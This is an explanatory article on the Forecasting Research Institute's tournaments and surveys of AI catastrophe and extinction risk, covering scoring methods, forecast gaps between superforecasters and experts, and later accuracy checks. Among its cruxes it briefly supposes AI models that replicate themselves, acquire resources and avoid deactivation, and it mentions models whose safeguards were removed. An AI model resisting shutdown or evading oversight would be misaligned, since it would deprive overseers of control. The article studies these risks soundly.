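# The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasts and their track record

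## The institute and its 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects numerical forecasts on questions of public importance and studies how to improve them. Much of its work concerns how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Its research director is Ezra Karger, an economist who also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied how well people predict events for about forty years.

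FRI grew out of Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournaments. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for a very large one on geopolitics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a test of whether people can improve their judgment at all. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. A few of them did well over a year or two, and Tetlock's team called them superforecasters. The term still means someone selected for high accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions with short deadlines.

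These tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

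None of this helps much with a question like human extinction by 2100. Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and those who predict survival have to wait most of a century. The score also barely differs between small probabilities. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00001, a difference that would be too small to notice amid the random variation in scores on other questions.

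Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to study such questions in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risk from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources, and many people were citing those numbers because they had nothing better. Karger said in an interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group believed. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes their plan, which pairs short-run questions with long-run ones. Events will settle the short-run questions, but these may have little to do with extinction. The long-run questions matter more, but answers to them can be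 scored only against other people's judgments. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who give away part of their wealth, funded the plan. IARPA and the foundation Open Philanthropy had supported the research on the scoring method. The institute took shape around the tournament, and its organisers still called themselves Tetlock's research team when recruitment opened in the spring of 2022.

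### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of FRI's own summaries swap the two figures, but its full report lists 80 experts by field. Of these, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate, and 15 were generalists who studied long-run threats to humanity. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

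Every participant had to forecast the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run, and could answer more. The team had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. An AI catastrophe in the XPT is an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. AI extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

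Participants first wrote down forecasts privately. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and in the fourth, each team read the other teams' conclusions and revised once more. Participants had to give reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

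FRI offered three kinds of payment to keep participants engaged. For questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030, it set aside money to reward accuracy, using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners got cash prizes. For the long-run questions, FRI used a newer method called reciprocal scoring.

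### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. The organisers choose people with strong records and split them into two groups that cannot see each other's answers. Each forecaster guesses the other group's median forecast, and the organisers pay more for a smaller squared distance between the guess and the actual median. Scores can be ready the day after both groups have answered, even for a question about 2100.

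Suppose a forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening but expects the other group's median to be 2%. She should answer 2%, because if she is right about the group, that earns her the full prize and 5% earns less. Reciprocal scoring alone would therefore miss her own belief, so each person in the XPT gave three answers: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. No money depended on the accuracy of the first answer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI's report mainly uses that answer, so this forecaster's 5% would go into the published median and her 2% only into her reciprocal score. The well-known risk estimates from the XPT therefore carried no direct reward for accuracy, although FRI has sometimes described them as incentivised.

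Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use a small game to argue that a rule like this can produce something better than lazy guessing. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But suppose all three know that at least one of them always does the work, and all expect that anyone who does the work will reach the same figure. Then the lazy answers are no longer equilibria, because the only way to match the diligent player is to do the work too.

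Their more formal model exposes what the argument depends on. Each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth, and more effort makes the signal more precise. She cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the average of the others, with weight π. Her best report is then

f = [α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (her estimate of the others' average)] / (α + π).

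If she thinks the others' signals are as unbiased as her own, the two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes. The forecaster who believes 5% and expects 2% doesn't meet that condition, and with equal weights she would report 3.5%. So the honesty result holds among people who expect to agree on average, but the two groups in the XPT plainly did not expect to agree on AI risk.

The paper proposing the method acknowledges this weakness and recommends recruiting people with records so good that nobody has reason to expect bias from them. That seems reasonable for geopolitics but less clearly so for AI, where people disagree partly about whose record counts. The paper also raises the problem of private information, which a forecaster has a motive to ignore if she thinks the other team lacks it. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a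 fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The paper suggests anonymous teams to prevent collusion, and required contributions to the discussion and prizes for good explanations to discourage laziness.

The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment that Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021. They asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One third competed for $100 prizes under Brier scoring, one third competed for the same prizes under reciprocal scoring by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On a standardised error scale, where lower is more accurate, the median forecaster scored −0.53 under Brier scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On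 a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). This is a good result for reciprocal scoring, but the questions covered only the next four weeks, and forecasters could look up plenty of relevant data.

In an earlier exercise, the same researchers asked two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how 13 policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but both teams were too optimistic about the pandemic. In August 2020 their median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year, and the actual count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but deaths had reached nearly three times that number by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted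 they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

In the XPT, the people with the best reciprocal scores, among both superforecasters and experts, tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This does not necessarily make the lower estimates more credible. Superforecasters owed their lead in reciprocal scoring to predicting other superforecasters better; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have been discussing forecasts with one another for years, so familiarity may explain the lead as well as judgment does. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That error lowers their reciprocal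 scores whether or not their worry is justified.

### The forecasts of AI risk

The medians at the end of the tournament, for events by 2100, were as follows. "Experts" means specialists in the risk concerned.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |

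Karger points to the last row, where the geological record supplies a base rate and the two groups agreed. If experts were simply worse than superforecasters at handling small probabilities, or more pessimistic about everything, they should have given higher numbers there too, not only for the risks that lack such a base rate.

The experts and superforecasters differed by less than three percentage points on the probability of human extinction from AI, but the experts' estimate was eight times as high. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the value of what would be lost, is therefore eight times as large on the experts' estimate. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and of extinction from AI by then at 0.0001%.

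Participants argued about how capable AI would become, whether it would share human aims, and whether people would hand it power. Those with low estimates doubted that making existing systems bigger would be enough, and pointed to decades of failed predictions of human-level machines. They expected regulators or ordinary caution to keep AI away from critical systems. Many also argued that killing nearly everyone would be hard. A few thousand survivors on remote islands or in uncontacted tribes would prevent extinction under the XPT's definition, and these participants thought a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Participants with high estimates replied that AI had been progressing faster than experts predicted, that people would be tempted to put AI in charge because it was efficient, and that if capabilities jumped suddenly, engineers might get only a few attempts at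 making such a system safe. They mentioned engineered pathogens and nuclear war as possible causes of mass death.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains some of the gap between the two groups, but not most of it. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or had transformed the world as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The groups were closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avert existential risks.

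Four months of debate changed the forecasts little. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5%, in private forecasts at the start, to 0.38% at the end, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" and warned against relying on the statistical significance of the experts' shift, since people on the same platform do not make independent forecasts and were all reading the same news. He recalled experts who based their forecast on Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, and neither side got any further. Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did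 so more freely because no outcome would prove them wrong. FRI followed the tournament with a smaller, more intensive study of the same disagreement.

### Criticisms of the sample and the method

The tournament started with only 32 AI experts, and that number shrank as about half of all the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Only 21 AI experts answered the question about extinction in the survey afterwards. The median forecast of such a small group can change when a handful of people leave.

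FRI recruited the experts through research organisations, university departments, companies, blogs and Twitter, and screened several hundred applicants on their publications and work history. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This probably raised the experts' risk estimates. Karger concedes that the experts were a "convenience sample" and would rather have started from a defined list of people, as the group AI Impacts does when it surveys researchers who have published computer science papers. But he thinks selection may also have worked in the other direction. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the problem to spend months forecasting it, and three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought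 the risks were not real. He also notes that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, though those surveys may have the same bias towards people who worry about the subject.

Several participants complained about the quality of the debate. One said that only about a third of his team joined in. Another had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and some sounded like ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. He replies that the same criticism applies to any survey of busy people, and that no earlier study of these risks got as much work out of its participants. He would now ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure. He thinks the dropouts made the measure of how far people changed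 their minds unreliable but did not distort the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. This assumes that the experts who left resembled those who stayed, but the people willing to finish such an odd project may also have been more open to unusual conclusions.

FRI may also have influenced participants' forecasts by showing them earlier estimates. The background material for the AI questions listed seven estimates of the risk: 5% four times, 10%, 0.05%, and "0 to 10%". The experts ended at 3%. Anchoring could also have held estimates down. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw 10% as the extreme view and did not want to look more extreme.

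FRI's survey of the public shows how strong such effects can be. Several hundred people gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 when asked in the ordinary way. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for odds of the form "one in so many". The median fell to one in 30 million. People may not understand what 2% means until they compare it with the odds of other events, or they may have just picked a number from the list. When the researchers removed the smallest numbers, several respondents chose whichever was now the lowest. One FRI staff member thought experts and superforecasters would be much less susceptible, because most of the experts had already considered the question and superforecasters routinely work with probabilities. That is plausible, but when Karger discussed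 the experiment in 2024, FRI had not yet tried it on either group.

The superforecasters earned that title on questions that ran for months, in a field where the past is a fair guide. Nobody has a track record on events eighty years away, and little research has examined whether anyone can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Karger does not dispute this. He also does not think the truth has to lie between the two groups' estimates, and he advises anyone whose conclusion would change if the estimate were 0.38% instead of 3% to be less confident in that conclusion. The tournament was designed partly so that accuracy on short-run questions could help people judge whom to trust on long-run ones. After 38 short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*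 (2025) reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

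## Why forecasters disagree about AI risk, and what would change their minds

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two sides had not argued enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were hearing the case for AI extinction for the first time and could hardly absorb it in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to identify in advance what evidence would change their minds.

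Twenty-two people took part. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find them. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million.

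The skeptics began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them put questions to specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The skeptics and the concerned participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's forecast on a larger question. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

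All this persuaded almost nobody. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, rather than to anything a skeptic had told them. FRI also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was still 32% and the skeptics' 1%, so the disagreement was not only about whether a small number of people would survive.

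Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a survey afterwards, each side could recognisably state most of the other's best arguments. The one notable omission was the concerned group's claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, which the skeptics left out. The skeptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

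The skeptics also distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue this way because there is no precedent to cite. Another answered that this does not make such arguments more reliable, and that it counts heavily against them that people with good forecasting records were not persuaded. How much this should count depends on whether people who forecast geopolitics well also forecast AI well.

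### What a crux is worth

To compare cruxes, FRI collected conditional forecasts: the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that some other event happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the catastrophe at 20%, and thinks a certain warning sign has a 25% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she will go up to 35%. If it doesn't, she will come down to 15%. These numbers fit together, because the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their chances, has to equal what she believes today:

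0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%.

She can't know yet which way she will move, but she can work out how far she expects to move:

0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points.

A terrifying event is a poor crux if a forecaster considers it nearly impossible, because she doesn't expect it to happen and would learn very little if it didn't.

FRI's measure, value of information, follows the same principle but uses logarithms, which give more weight to changes among small probabilities than subtraction does. FRI then divides the result by the maximum possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The invented crux scores about 4% on this scale, so single-digit scores are stronger than they look. At least half the concerned participants had a crux that scored 5% or more, and at least half the skeptics had one that scored about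 10% or more.

Arithmetic also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%.

### The cruxes they found

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four. The strongest shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but gave it a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it 25%.

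Rosenberg and colleagues work through the middle case among all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The skeptic was at 0.2% and would hardly move on either answer. The concerned participant was at 22.9%. A yes would raise that to 30.5%, widening the gap between them to about 30 points, and a no would lower it to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Both thought a no more likely, so they should expect the gap to narrow by about one percentage point, or 5%. Most of the expected convergence comes from years passing without a yes.

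For questions that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. If three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. The skeptics' estimate would move to 1% if the median superforecaster's reached 5%. A trusted colleague's change of mind is a reasonable sign of new evidence, but it gives the two groups little evidence to examine together. Six questions made no difference to the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before release.

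The individual numbers are unreliable. FRI asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would change their risk estimate to 37% if this happened. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. FRI also resampled its 11 participants per side to test how much the question rankings depended on chance, and only a few questions reliably kept their rank.

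One of the cruxes has, in substance, already come true. FRI asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). FRI left the formal ruling to a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers. Judging by the participants' own forecasts, this should change their views very little. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it happened. The METR question, which matters far more, runs until the end of 2030.

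### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of harms from AI over a longer period: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The two groups' medians were much closer overall, but the groups expected the harm at very different times.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
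|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected the delay because they thought a long tail of tasks would still need people and progress in physical skills would be slow. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

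So part of the dispute is about pace. But the groups agree partly because the wider list of outcomes includes misery and mass death short of extinction. On the narrower question of whether AI will deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, the groups' medians were 12% and 0.02%.

### Looking for better questions

Most of these cruxes may have been weak only because nobody had thought of the right ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched for better ones more systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would shift it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. That chance could be conditional on an earlier event the interviewee had named, so the answers formed a branching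 tree.

The team wrote 75 precise questions from these interviews, and eight superforecasters made the conditional forecasts needed to measure how informative each question was. The team compared 13 of the new questions with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

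The best new question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would fail. It scored 6.3% of the possible maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Another strong question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like prevent 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year.

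The questions were nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms, but that is a weak comparison, because people on those platforms pick questions that interest them and nobody had designed the popular ones to bear on extinction. The eight raters were relatively skeptical superforecasters working quickly, and experts cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. Several of the most informative questions also describe serious harm already under way, so they would provide a warning rather late. Anyone can now forecast the extinction question and four of the strongest indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting site.

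### The panel on biological risk

FRI's next large exercise in conditional forecasting, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), covered the narrower danger of human-caused epidemics. FRI recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. More than half of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. FRI asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how this would change if AI reached various levels of ability. One of these conditions was met almost at once.

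The median expert gave 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, the test score raised the estimate slightly more than the practical ability it is supposed to hint at, so small differences between these scenarios probably mean little.

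The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built to measure skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on matched questions. The panel's condition concerned teams of experts, so FRI and SecureBio also compared o3 with teams, and found in April 2025 that it did as well as the best team. Most panelists had not expected this until after 2030. SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that outscored every expert.

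The result shows that the panel was badly wrong about timing, but not whether 1.5% was the right risk estimate once the condition held. What happens by the end of 2028 won't settle that either, since the Brier scores for forecasts of 1.5% and 0.3% will barely differ if no such epidemic happens.

Indirect evidence from a later survey does not favour the higher figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The question covered accidental and deliberate releases, and outbreaks that either killed 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median forecast was 0.3% again, even though AI had met the panel's condition months earlier. The comparison is loose because the respondents were different people and included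 a larger share of superforecasters. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people will change their forecasts as much as their conditional forecasts suggest once the condition is met.

The same survey asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of "uplift", meaning how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt several laboratory tasks, three of which it treated as central. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not significant. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but the samples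 were too small to draw firm conclusions from that ranking.

So the experts in FRI's biorisk panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and most forecasters in the later survey overestimated how much it would help people with lab work. The trial's success rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also didn't test people with some training or models released since then.

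When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. They expected a lower success rate, however, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

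### Risk forecasts in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's roughly monthly survey of AI forecasts, returned to the XPT's question about AI catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), FRI asked the panel to assume two different speeds of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The expert medians for the probability of an AI catastrophe were:

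| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Superforecasters were no less concerned than experts about smaller-scale harm. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

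Worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the forecasts do not imply that rapid progress itself multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five, or that slowing down would divide it by five. Rosenberg and colleagues had run into the same problem in the adversarial collaboration. A forecaster might raise her estimate if governments passed strict AI laws, even if she didn't think the laws were harmful, because governments might only pass them once AI had become frightening. Participants also disagreed about whether explosive economic growth should raise or lower their estimates. Ten thought it would mean more risk and eight thought it would mean less, some of the eight because humanity would have survived a year with very powerful AI.

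The LEAP median risks for 2100, 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, could differ this much even if speed itself did no harm. Suppose the risk depends only on whether countries and companies are racing each other and neglecting safety, and is 11% if they are and 1% if they aren't. Suppose also that racing speeds up progress, so that 90% of worlds with rapid progress have a race but only 10% of worlds with slow progress do. The risk is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% with rapid progress and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% with slow progress. In this example, a government that slowed progress without ending the race would not change the risk. The LEAP panelists did think speed itself mattered, because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They therefore probably thought speed caused some of the difference between 2% and 10%, but FRI did not ask them how much.

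## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which FRI released in September 2025, scores the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group put on the result that AI achieved.

| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | Experts |
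|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for secondary-school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal score, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts. The ratios run from 2.2 to 3.7. The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected and anyone who misjudged that would have missed on all four tests. The combined evidence is therefore probably closer in strength to one of the single ratios than to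 the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying them would give. It also has little bearing on how dangerous AI is, since a person can expect AI to win medals in mathematics and still think people will keep it under control.

The experts may have forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters because specialists tend to expect their own field to move fast, and AI did, rather than because they knew more about AI. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but they were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

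These errors roughly cancelled out, so the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy the Forecasting Research Institute put at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants could not beat two rules that require no expertise, one that assumes the latest known value will stay the same and one that extends the recent trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

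FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, but it measured accuracy on the same mixed set of questions. Participants were scored on forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so those who forecast AI well could still differ from the rest in their views on AI risk. But the overall scores don't favor either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI or the experts' 3%.

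### The XPT's forecasts of general AI

The XPT also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five experts answered. The spread of the experts' answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' narrowed by about two-fifths. The 2030 deadline is four years away.

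The 1% is hard to interpret because the superforecasters' answers depended so much on the wording of the question. In the survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. That is lower than the chance they had given of Bostrom announcing AGI by 2050. In a third question, they forecast the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game from 100 hours of play. Their median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Nine AI experts gave a median of 2046, with an interval starting in 2029.

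Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model that estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford that much. Hadshar replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' median forecasts about the money and computing power behind AI training, but kept her estimate of the computation required. This lowered the chance that someone could afford the computation from 8% to about 3% by 2030, and from 46% to about 20% by 2050.

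These forecasts of transformative AI come from the model, not directly from the superforecasters. For 2070, the model gave about 35%, but when FRI asked the superforecasters directly for the chance of AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, they said 3.8%. Either they thought affordable computation would fall well short of what is needed, or they had not considered how their answers related to each other. Actual training costs can be used to test the inputs, but not Cotra's estimate of what transformative AI requires, which the 3% also depends on.

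### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

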